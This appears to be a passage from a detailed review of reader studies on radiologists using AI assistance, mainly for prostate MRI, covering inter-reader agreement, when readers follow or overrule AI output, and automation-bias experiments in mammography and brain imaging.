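In the unaided column, this gives 0.20 − 0.32 / 2 = 0.04. The formula works because exactly one reader is wrong whenever the two disagree. So if disagreement falls by ten percentage points and accuracy stays the same, the share of men both readers get wrong rises by five points.

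With AI, the Harbin novices' sensitivity for cancer of any grade rose from 71% to 79% and their specificity from 46% to 58%. If these percentages apply to men and not to individual lesions, the formula implies that the two novices disagreed about roughly 20% of the men when they read without AI and 15% when they read with it, and that the share they both got wrong fell from about 33% to 25%. They agreed more because they were right more often, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the readers rarely gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI output.

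Winkel and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. Their readers' AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.88, but the reference standard was the consensus of three radiologists, not biopsy, and Siemens had trained its software partly on radiologists' judgements. The readers may have become better at finding cancer, or they may have started to score more like other radiologists usually do, including making the same mistakes.

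The largest rise in agreement came with only a modest change in accuracy. Gelikman, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Prostate Biparametric MRI Interpretation*, tested software from the US National Cancer Institute on scans of 180 men. Hall (2025), in *Adjunctive AI Bolsters Lesion-Level PPVs for csPCa in International bpMRI Study*, gives the main results:

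| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on lesion scores | 33.6% | 74.8% |
| Agreement on patient scores | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Marked lesions that were significant cancer | 67.2% | 77.2% |
| Significant cancers found | 48.0% | 44.4% |

The readers' marks were more often correct, but the readers found slightly fewer cancers, and Russo and colleagues note that the patient-level AUROC did not change. According to Ponsiglione and colleagues, the readers in this study began with the software's findings and then reviewed them. Starting from the same marks probably explains much of the increase in agreement. It also makes several readers likely to overlook the same cancer if the software has not marked it. Gelikman and colleagues themselves conclude that the sensitivity needs to improve.

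Readers can also become equally accurate without agreeing more. Labus, Altmann and colleagues (2023), in *A concurrent, deep learning–based computer-aided detection system for prostate multiparametric MRI*, tested the Siemens software with two experienced and two less experienced radiologists on 172 men. With the software, the AUROC of the less experienced pair rose from 0.68 to 0.80. That of the experienced pair rose from 0.81 to 0.84, which was not a significant change, so the gap between the pairs shrank from 0.13 to 0.04. This does not show that the readers gave the same men the same scores, because two readers with the same AUROC can be wrong about different men. The correlation between the readers' categories and the Gleason score also rose with AI, from 0.45 to 0.57, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

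AI can make radiologists more accurate while reducing their agreement with each other. In *Impact of artificial intelligence assisted lesion detection on radiologists' interpretation* (2025), two radiologists read the scans of 53 men with and without AI. With AI, one reader's AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82 and the other's from 0.69 to 0.78, but the share of lesions they scored similarly fell from 81% to 59%. Only one reader's PI-RADS scores changed significantly with the software. If one reader follows the software more than the other does, their scores can diverge.

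## When radiologists follow or overrule the AI

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the Chen of the earlier meta-analysis) used scans with biopsy results and recorded what readers did each time the AI disagreed with them. Eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy took part, and five rated their experience with prostate MRI as advanced or expert.

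In Study 1, each radiologist read 75 scans, 23 of them from men with clinically significant cancer. They answered "cancer" or "no cancer", saw the AI's answer and an outline of any lesion it had marked, and then gave a final answer. Study 2 took place at least 30 days later. The radiologists first saw their own accuracy in Study 1, the AI's accuracy, and how many of their changed answers had been right. They then read 100 scans, 32 of them with significant cancer, with the AI's answer on screen from the start. Fifty of these scans came from Study 1.

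### Accuracy of the readers and the AI

| Share of answers that were right | Study 1 | Study 2 | The 50 scans in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 63.2% | Not tested | 62.5% |
| Readers with AI, Study 1 | 66.2% | – | 65.7% |
| Readers with AI, Study 2 | – | 69.6% | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 69.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

The AI made the readers more accurate, but they remained less accurate than the AI alone. Their accuracy rose from 66.2% in Study 1 to 69.6% in Study 2, but on the 50 scans that appeared in both studies, they did slightly worse the second time. The other 50 scans in Study 2 were easier, at least for the AI, which got 41 of them right. The rise therefore does not show that the readers learned to use the AI better.

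On the shared scans, the readers were slightly more confident in Study 2 than without AI (3.43 against 3.34 on a five-point scale), but their accuracy was not significantly higher. They were also faster, taking a median of 116 seconds per scan. In Study 1, the median was 123 seconds for the unaided answer and 145 seconds once they had reviewed the AI's answer.

The AI's lead over the readers is less certain than Chen and colleagues suggest. In Study 1, the AI was correct on 52 of 75 scans, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 79% for its accuracy. They report a narrower interval, 64.7% to 73.8%, because they treated the eight readings of each scan as if they came from different scans. Their significance tests have the same problem.

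### What readers did when the AI disagreed

In Study 1, readers disagreed with the AI on an average of 22.6 of the 75 scans and switched to its answer on 4.6 of those, or 20%. Seven of the eight readers switched in 9% to 28% of their disagreements. The eighth disagreed only eight times, switched six times, and ended with the same accuracy as the AI.

The published counts fill in the four-cell table from the start of this report, with 600 readings in all:

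| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader right at first | 307 readings, 3 changed to a wrong answer | 72 readings, 8 changed to a wrong answer (11%) |
| Reader wrong at first | 109 readings, 29 corrected (27%) | 112 readings, none changed |

The readers therefore corrected about a quarter of their errors when the AI was right, and gave up about a ninth of their correct answers when it was wrong. They were more willing to switch when the AI was right, so they were not following it blindly. Automation bias can explain at most the eight harmful changes in the top right cell. In the other three harmful changes, one reader dropped a correct suspicion of cancer that the AI's score supported.

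The Chicago readers changed 40 of their 600 answers (7%), making 29 corrective changes and 11 harmful ones. That is close to the 6% in Naples, where Ponsiglione and colleagues also showed readers the AI output immediately after they gave their own score, but in Naples the corrective and harmful changes roughly cancelled out.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two reasons why readers may do worse than they could with an AI's help. They may follow it too often or too rarely, or they may be poor at telling its good advice from its bad. The readers in Study 1 gave 397 right answers. Following the AI in every disagreement would have raised that to 416, and following it only when it was right would have raised it to 488. Relying on the AI more often could therefore have added 19 right answers, while a further 72 depended on knowing when to trust it.

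### Followed and overruled answers in Study 2

In Study 2, the readers' answer matched the AI's in 627 of 800 readings and differed in 173. According to the paper's text, readers were right in 87.3% of the readings where they followed the AI and 35.3% of those where they overruled it. But the paper's table shows 496 right answers among the 627 matches, or 79.1%, and only that figure fits the overall accuracy of 69.6%.

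When readers overruled the AI, they were right in 61 readings (35.3%) and the AI was right in 112 (64.7%), since with only two possible answers one of them had to be right. The difference of 51 readings is 6.4% of the 800, which accounts for the whole gap between the readers' accuracy of 69.6% and the AI's 76.0%. All eight readers were wrong in more than half of their overrules, so each would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI every time.

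The 79.1% does not show that following the AI made readers accurate, because readers and AI tend to agree on easy scans and many of the matching answers would have been the same without AI. In 416 of the 453 Study 1 readings that ended in a match, the reader had given the AI's answer before seeing it.

Two readers who never see each other's answers, and so cannot help each other, would also be right more often when they agree. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 49% of scans and both are wrong about 9%. They therefore agree on 58% of scans and are right in 84% of those, compared with 70% of all scans for each reader.

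### Overruling an alarm and overruling an all-clear

Whether readers were right to overrule the AI depended heavily on its answer. The table counts every reading whose final answer differed from the AI's.

| Final answers | Reader right, Study 1 | Reader right, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI "cancer", reader "no cancer" | 48 of 68 (71%) | 46 of 72 (64%) |
| AI "no cancer", reader "cancer" | 16 of 79 (20%) | 15 of 101 (15%) |

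The readers were good at rejecting the AI's false alarms. Most of their errors came from suspecting cancer on scans where the AI had marked nothing. Twilt and colleagues' readers seem to have had the same difficulty, since with AI they kept most of the false positives they had made without it.

In Study 1, readers who disagreed with the AI deferred to its negative and positive answers at similar rates, although the negative answers were right far more often. When only the reader suspected cancer, the AI was right in 81% of 101 readings, and readers gave up their suspicion in 22 (22%). When only the AI's answer was "cancer", it was right in 34% of 80 readings, and readers accepted it in 15 (19%). A reader who knew this could have gained accuracy by deferring more often to the AI's negative answers and less often to its positive ones.

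In her doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology*, Chen (2025) draws a practical rule from a similar pattern in the 50 shared scans: answer "cancer" only if both the reader and the AI do. Applied to all 75 scans in Study 1, this rule would have been right in 442 of 600 readings (74%), better than the AI's 69%. But its sensitivity would have been only 68%, compared with 78% for the unaided readers and 83% for the AI. Most hospitals would reject a rule that misses almost a third of significant cancers.

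The rule does well only because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. In Study 1, only the reader suspected cancer in 101 readings, and the man had significant cancer in 19 of them. Always dropping these suspicions would have avoided 82 false alarms but missed 19 cancers, a ratio of about 4.3 to 1. A doctor who considers a missed cancer more than 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm should keep the suspicion. When only the AI's answer was "cancer", there were 53 false alarms and 27 cancers, so the break-even ratio was about 2 to 1.

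Chen also tested rules that weight the two kinds of error differently. As missed cancers count for more, the best rule changes from requiring both to suspect cancer, to copying the AI, and finally to answering "cancer" if either does. (The thesis labels the two ends of this scale the wrong way round, as "specificity" where only missed cancers count and "sensitivity" where only false alarms do.)

### Whether readers relied too little on the AI

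Chen and colleagues conclude that the readers did worse than the AI because they relied on it too little. Their data support this if the goal is accuracy. In both studies, readers rejected more correct AI answers than wrong ones, and they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The data support the conclusion less strongly if the goal is to decide who needs a biopsy.

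Readers had to answer yes or no, which makes their disagreements with the AI harder to interpret. With PI-RADS, a radiologist could have put a doubtful lesion in category 3, where European guidelines let PSA density guide the decision to biopsy. In Study 1, the men whom only the reader suspected had a 19% risk of significant cancer, about the average for category 3. "Cancer" was usually the wrong answer for these men, but "no cancer" would have implied that they needed no further assessment. Some readers may have answered "cancer" because they would have wanted a biopsy. Yes-or-no answers also don't show smaller effects of the AI, such as a reader lowering a lesion from category 4 to category 3.

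The AI's accuracy was also modest. Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,211 public scans from the PI-CAI challenge. They report AUROCs of 0.730 and 0.790 for the two studies, but they calculated these from the AI's yes-or-no outputs, which makes each AUROC the average of sensitivity and specificity. Using its continuous scores, the AUROC was 0.80 on the 200 scans set aside for testing. The combined PI-CAI system had an AUROC of 0.91, but its test set included men without a biopsy, whose scans are often easier to classify.

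When the AI and a reader disagreed in Study 1, the AI was right only 60% of the time, so the readers had some reason to trust their own judgment. They also rated the AI poorly in surveys after each study, scoring its accuracy at 2.4 and then 2.1 out of 5, and their trust in it at 3 and then 2.5. These ratings fell even though the page at the start of Study 2 had shown the readers how the AI's accuracy compared with their own. They complained about false alarms, missed lesions and poor performance in the transition zone.

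Readers followed the AI more in Study 2, but the study cannot show why, because it introduced performance feedback and the early display of the AI's answer at the same time. Either change, or the practice readers had gained in Study 1, could have affected their behaviour. Testing the two changes separately would require groups that received only one of them. The small rise in final agreement with the AI, from 75.5% to 78.4%, may also come from the easier new scans, because readers agree more often with an AI that makes fewer mistakes.

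Chen looks only at the 50 shared scans, which removes the effect of the new ones. The table shows how often each reader's final answer matched the AI's when their unaided Study 1 answer had not. The last row shows the rate that would have given each reader the highest accuracy.

| Reader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, Study 1 | 7% | 12% | 75% | 19% | 13% | 19% | 21% | 6% |
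| Followed the AI, Study 2 | 36% | 41% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| Best rate for accuracy | 50% | 53% | 75% | 44% | 63% | 24% | 71% | 44% |

In Study 1, seven of the eight readers followed the AI too rarely by this standard, Reader 6 slightly and the other six by a wide margin. In Study 2, the average rate was 49%, close to the average best rate of 53%, although Readers 4, 6 and 8 followed the AI too often. Accuracy on these scans still did not improve, which suggests that the readers were following the AI on the wrong scans.

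These rates are rough because each reader disagreed with the AI about perhaps 15 of the 50 scans, and Chen calculated the best rate from the same biopsy results she used to judge the readers. Readers' ordinary inconsistency also inflates the Study 2 rates. Each answer is compared with the reader's unaided answer from at least a month earlier, and because only two answers are possible, any change of mind about a disputed scan counts as following the AI, even if the reader would have changed their answer anyway.

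### Majority votes of assisted readers

Chen and colleagues also took a majority vote of the eight radiologists' answers for each scan, using their stated confidence to break ties.

| Right answers | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader without AI | 63.2% | Not tested |
| Vote of readers without AI | 68.0% | Not tested |
| Average reader with AI | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| Vote of readers with AI | 73.3% | 75.0% |
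| AI alone | 69.3% | 76.0% |

A majority vote helps when readers make different mistakes. If three readers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The vote is no better than the AI if all three copy it. Voting raised the accuracy of the assisted readers in Chicago by 7 percentage points in Study 1 and 5 in Study 2, so their mistakes evidently still differed.

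In Study 1, no single reader beat the AI, but the vote of the assisted readers did, with one more cancer found and two fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues report the difference as significant (p = 0.046), but it amounts to three scans out of 75. Even if the vote and the AI had differed on only those three scans, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). In Study 2, the vote was right on one fewer scan than the AI. On the 50 scans shared by both studies, the vote was right on one more scan than the AI in Study 1 and on the same number in Study 2.

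The result suggests that radiologists had something to add to the AI, but it does not yet establish that a group of them would reliably beat it. A hospital could rarely spare eight radiologists for each scan. Two or three might provide some of the benefit, but Chen and colleagues report only the vote of all eight.

### Novice and experienced readers in Harbin

The Harbin study, *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1*, was much larger and used PI-RADS categories. Besides the two novices, two radiologists with 8 and 10 years of prostate experience scored the MRI scans of all 646 men with and without the software. Li and colleagues found that readers rarely changed a correct judgement to match a wrong output, and more often corrected a wrong judgement.

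In the four-cell table, that means few switches in the top right cell and more in the bottom left, the same direction as in Chicago. The abstract includes no counts for "rarely" and "more often", and does not separate the changes by experience. For novices, though, the net effect was a gain of 8 percentage points in sensitivity and 12 in specificity. If these figures refer to men, an average novice correctly classified about 24 more of the 297 men with cancer and 42 more of the 349 without it.

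Corrective changes therefore outnumbered harmful ones by about 66 per novice, or 10% of readings, compared with 3% in Chicago. A difference of 66 could come from 76 corrective changes and 10 harmful ones, or from 166 and 100. Readers' ordinary inconsistency would account for some changes of each kind.

The main analysis counted any prostate cancer, including grade group 1, as a positive result. Raising a score from 2 to 3 for a man with a grade group 1 tumour therefore counted as a correction, although he might have been better off without the diagnosis. The benefit remained when only clinically significant cancer counted as positive, with the four readers' sensitivity rising from 76% to 82% and their specificity from 47% to 57%.

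With AI, experienced readers' AUROC for any cancer rose from 0.757 to 0.794, and their gains in sensitivity were not statistically significant. Novices' AUROC rose more, from 0.684 to 0.744, but remained slightly below that of experienced readers without AI. Novices make more mistakes on their own, so correct AI output can fix more of them. They can therefore gain more even if they accept good and bad advice at the same rates as experienced readers, so their larger gain does not show that they were better at judging the AI's advice.

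Software quality may also explain why the Harbin readers benefited more than those in Chicago. *Adjunctive AI Provides Over 18 Percent Higher Lesion-Level Sensitivity on Prostate MRI* (Hall, 2025) cites an earlier study of United Imaging's prostate software, which found that the software alone and radiologists using it both detected significantly more lesions than unassisted radiologists.

### Why rare harmful changes can still matter

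If the AI is usually right, readers have few chances to make a harmful change towards a wrong AI answer, so such changes will be rare even among readers who readily defer to the AI. In Chicago, readers made eight such changes, which were 1.3% of all readings but 11% of the readings where one was possible.

A hypothetical radiologist is right about 800 of 1,000 scans and switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, regardless of who is right. In this example, the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's.

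| AI's accuracy | Harmful changes | Corrective changes | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 95 | 875 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 800 |
| 70% | 120 | 70 | 750 |

With the most accurate AI, harmful changes make up only 2% of readings, and the radiologist benefits greatly overall. But of the 50 scans the AI gets wrong, the radiologist would have read 40 correctly alone and reads only 20 correctly with the AI. A hospital that keeps a radiologist mainly to catch the AI's mistakes therefore loses half of that protection.

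The same habit becomes harmful if the AI's accuracy falls, for instance after a change of scanner. At 70% accuracy, the radiologist does worse with AI than without it, even though they behave as before. A study with a very accurate AI would be unlikely to reveal this problem. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes only five errors in 100 scans, too few to measure how readers respond to them. Researchers in other kinds of imaging have therefore deliberately inserted wrong AI outputs.

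## Experiments with wrong AI suggestions in other kinds of imaging

No published experiment appears to have given radiologists deliberately wrong PI-RADS scores. The controlled experiments reviewed in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases.

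### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists score mammograms with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which served as a model for PI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from what seemed to be a new AI product. The AI was a sham, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

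The table gives the share of mammograms that each group scored correctly. The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Radiologists | Average experience | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

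The radiologists never scored the mammograms without suggestions, so the fall from about 80% to 20% combines the help they got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A simple model can separate these effects. Suppose a radiologist adopts a fraction f of all suggestions, right or wrong, and otherwise gives their own answer, which is correct in a fraction u of cases.

Accuracy when the AI is right = f + (1 − f) × u

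Accuracy when the AI is wrong = (1 − f) × u

The difference between the two is f. By this estimate, the three groups adopted 60%, 57% and 37% of the suggestions, and would have been right about 49%, 57% and 72% of the time on their own. They appeared equally accurate when the AI was right only because the less experienced radiologists followed its suggestions more often.

Under the same model, inexperienced radiologists would have scored 62% of the 40 test cases correctly with the sham AI, compared with 49% alone. Very experienced radiologists would have done about the same with it (71%) as alone (72%). The experiment shows that wrong suggestions misled radiologists, but not that the system made them worse overall. The model is rough, because radiologists probably reject some wrong suggestions that look implausible, and the 12 cases may have been harder or easier than the other 28.

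Much of this could apply to PI-RADS. Like BI-RADS, it runs from low to high suspicion and depends partly on judgement. With either scale, a radiologist can adopt a suggested category without first describing the lesion. Both also influence who has a biopsy, in different ways. A BI-RADS 3 means a cancer risk of at most 2% and usually leads to another scan after some months, while a 4 normally leads to a biopsy. A PI-RADS 3 carries a risk of about 20%, and doctors use PSA density to help decide what to do next.

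Dratsch and colleagues counted only the exact category as correct. On either scale, a 5 in place of a 4 would count as an error even though both lead to a biopsy, so the 19.8% does not mean that four in five women would have received the wrong care. The exact category is also harder to establish for PI-RADS, since two readers in Smith and colleagues' study gave the same lesion the same category only 46% of the time. If an experiment planted errors of a single PI-RADS category, it would be hard to distinguish automation bias from ordinary disagreement between readers.

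A wrong suggestion can also change what a doctor recommends without changing the score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation with breast imaging residents in which wrong risk estimates did not significantly lower the accuracy of BI-RADS scores but did significantly impair decisions about care. When residents chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the estimate in their recommendation 19.4% of the time. In the Naples study of prostate MRI, residents' ratings of cancer risk rose after they saw the AI's output, but their PI-RADS categories hardly changed. A study that records only categories could therefore miss an effect on biopsies.

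### False aneurysms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used real output, including mistakes, from a commercial program called mdbrain. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed, on 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries. On ten scans, mdbrain had marked normal anatomy, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. On the other ten, all its marks were correct.

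Each reader saw every scan with and without the AI's marks, so the researchers could compare each reader's judgments of the same spot with and without a false mark. The sessions were an average of 45 days apart. Half of the scans had marks in the first session and the other half in the second. Before they began, the readers saw five sample scans, all with correct marks, which the researchers had chosen partly to build trust. The researchers also instructed them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

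The inexperienced readers were residents with at most a year of neuroradiology. The moderately experienced ones were board-certified radiologists, and the very experienced ones were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each group had three readers, so each group made 30 judgments of the ten false findings.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
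| The same, with AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Follow-up advised for it, without AI | 10 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| The same, with AI | 22 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Real aneurysms found, without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| The same, with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Seconds per scan, without AI | 228 | 157 | 154 |
| The same, with AI | 164 | 126 | 118 |

Only the inexperienced readers' ratings and follow-up advice changed significantly. Many of their new ratings may have been "likely not present", which expresses doubt rather than a wrong diagnosis. The doubt still led them to advise 12 more MRI scans for harmless findings, but they did not advise more catheter angiography, a more invasive test.

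The inexperienced readers also benefited most from the correct marks. The 20 scans contained 12 aneurysms, so the group had 36 chances to find one, and it found about 11 more with AI. In this study, those extra detections seem worth the 12 needless follow-ups.

The trade-off between extra aneurysms found and needless follow-ups would be worse in routine practice, where aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have one, and that the software has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. In 10,000 people, it would correctly flag about 182 and falsely flag about 1,617. If inexperienced readers reacted to each mark as they did in the study, they would advise about 12 needless follow-ups for every extra aneurysm they found.

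The very experienced readers saved almost a quarter of their time and did not become more suspicious of the false findings. They might still behave differently in a clinic. Two readers said the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they did not believe in, in which case the software would still change the patient's care.

### Cancers that the AI missed

Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms, but Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, also tested cancers that the AI had missed. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with prompts from Lunit, a commercial product, while a camera tracked their eyes. The team had purposely included 28 mammograms that the AI got wrong, 14 with missed cancers and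 14 with false alarms.

The readers' median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. Their median specificity on the AI's false alarms rose from 21% to 39%.

One reason for the difference is that, without AI, the median reader was already wrong about 11 of the 14 healthy women whom the AI falsely flagged, so the false prompts had few correct answers to change. Readers without AI gave many more correct answers on the cancers that the AI missed, so the lack of a prompt could cause more errors.

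The AI also scored each marked area out of 100 and showed a prompt for any score of 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false positive on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The study counted these prompts as an AI error, but the low scores may have rightly reassured the readers.

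The readers became less likely to report cancer on both the missed cancers and the false alarms. Because everyone read without AI first, a general change in strictness between the two rounds could explain part of both results. But a fall of 32 percentage points would be very large for that cause alone.

The eye tracking offers only limited support for the idea that readers stopped searching. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. AuntMinnie gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without prompts, over which the difference is less than one fixation. On false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, believe that reduced search effort left lesions undetected. But the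 changes are so small that many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

Earlier research fits the main result better. According to *The message matters*, a study of how computer prompts affect visual search, people miss more cancers when a prompt fails to mark them than when they have no prompts. However, RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study in which AI improved cancer detection and drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas.

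### Heat maps beside a wrong category

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested whether explaining an AI's suggestion helps radiologists reject it when it is wrong. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with the AI's BI-RADS-like category, and finally with the category and a heat map. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. AuntMinnieEurope describes the study in *AI can mislead radiologists*.

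The heat maps came from a method called Grad-CAM. The late layers of an image network contain many small maps, each showing where a learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM works out how strongly each map affects the network's output, then adds the maps together with those weights:

heat map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the first map, and w₁ is the average change in the output when activity in that map rises slightly. The result shows which parts of the image supported the network's answer, but not why they did or whether the answer is right.

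For half of the shifted cases, the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding. For the other half, they answered before seeing the suggestion, and the team counted how often they then changed a correct answer to the wrong category.

| Followed the wrong category | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI shown after a first answer | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

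With the AI shown first and no heat map, the least experienced readers followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Adding heat maps reduced the rate for the least experienced readers to 20.0%. Each experience group had only two readers, so these differences are weak evidence about the effect of experience in general.

The benefit of heat maps is less certain than the table suggests. Every radiologist used them in the last of the three sessions, after reading the same mammograms twice and with more practice using the AI. With heat maps, the odds of following a wrong suggestion shown first were 62% lower based on the counts, but 44% lower in the study's adjusted model.

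The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped radiologists notice them. They changed the AI's category, and if they left the heat map unchanged, it still reflected the AI's original assessment, so a radiologist could notice that the two did not match. When real software makes a mistake, the heat map and the category come from the same faulty assessment, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

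The experiment found the opposite of Pesapane's plausible warning, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that a heat map can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Sánchez notes, as reasons for caution, that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same output and that small changes to the image can alter them. The interface in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also displayed a heat map, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* shows, and the radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions.

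Pesapane also advises residents to read the images before opening the AI's output. His own study gives little support for this advice, since radiologists followed the AI's wrong category almost as often when they had already given an answer.

### Why the prostate studies found less

Prostate readers who saw real AI output changed few scores, and those in Chicago rejected correct AI answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. In the Chicago study, Chen and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong and the reader had been right, the reader switched in 8 of 72 readings (11%). The matching figure for Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists was probably close to 40%. They were right on about 86% of the unaltered cases without AI. At that rate, about 155 of their 180 first answers on the shifted cases would have been correct, and they abandoned 61.

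| Study | Share of cases with wrong AI output | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of the test cases | Invented |
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | Real errors, selected by the researchers |
| Taib and colleagues | 47% | Real errors, selected by the researchers |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 30% | Real output, shifted by one category |
| Chen and colleagues, prostate | 31% in Study 1, 24% in Study 2 | Real errors, as they occurred |

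Part of the contrast comes from which cases the AI gets wrong. Real software tends to fail on difficult scans, which also mislead people. In Chicago, the readers had been right in only 39% of the readings where the AI was wrong, so in most of them the AI could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers who add errors deliberately can put them on easy cases, where most readers would have been right. This makes harmful changes more common overall, but it cannot explain why readers who had been right also switched to the AI's wrong answer more often in these experiments.

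Trust probably explains some of that. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues' readers with five correct examples. The Chicago readers had no such introduction, and their trust in the AI was only moderate and fell over time. Accepting a wrong suggestion also required a smaller change in Milan, where readers moved by one category, than in Chicago, where they reversed a verdict of "cancer" or "no cancer".

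Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A sham AI may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a real one. The more serious problem is that invented errors may not resemble the mistakes real software makes.

Sánchez also objects that the AI suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. This is a fair point about breast screening, but less so about prostate MRI. Among the men who had biopsies in Freiburg, the Siemens software was wrong about 30% of the time when category 3 and above counted as positive. The rate would be lower among all men who have a scan, since many have clearly normal images. It is also unclear whether a high error rate makes automation bias look larger or smaller, because it gives readers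 more chances to be misled, but readers who notice the mistakes may stop trusting the AI.

None of the readers' decisions affected a patient, which could make readers careless about checking suggestions, though Kim and colleagues suspect they searched more thoroughly than they would in a busy clinic. Time pressure may matter more in breast screening, where Taib and colleagues' readers took about half a minute per case, than in prostate MRI, where the Chicago readers took about two minutes. But none of these experiments compared hurried with unhurried reading.

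The prostate studies may also have missed one kind of automation bias, in which readers stop searching early because the AI has marked nothing. In the Naples study and the first Chicago study, readers saw the AI's output only after they had searched the scan, so it could not have had this effect. Taib and colleagues' readers had the prompts while they searched, which is closer to how many hospitals use such software. Twilt and colleagues also showed prostate readers the AI's output from the start, but did not report how the readers did on the cancers the AI missed.

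Short experiments cannot show how trust changes over years of use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun checking it less carefully, and the rejection rate alone does not show which.

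## Automated scores in routine reporting

In a hospital, the AI's output appears in the tools radiologists use to write their reports, rather than on a test screen as in a reader study. A urologist then uses the signed report to decide about a biopsy.

### From the scanner to the signed report

After a scan, the hospital's image archive sends the T2-weighted and diffusion images to the software, which returns an overlay and a summary for the radiologist. In the PAROS report shown by Castellana and colleagues, the first page gives the prostate volume and displays every lesion, with category 4 and 5 lesions in red. Later pages show each lesion on the T2-weighted image, the diffusion image and the ADC map. Other products fill in parts of a structured report, which the radiologist checks, edits and signs.

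Accepting a prefilled category takes a radiologist less effort than changing it. No study of prostate MRI appears to have compared prefilled and empty fields. The nearest evidence is Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, in which radiologists were far less accurate when the suggested category was wrong than when it was right. A prefilled prostate volume that is too small can also raise the calculated PSA density of a man in category 3 above the biopsy threshold without changing his score.

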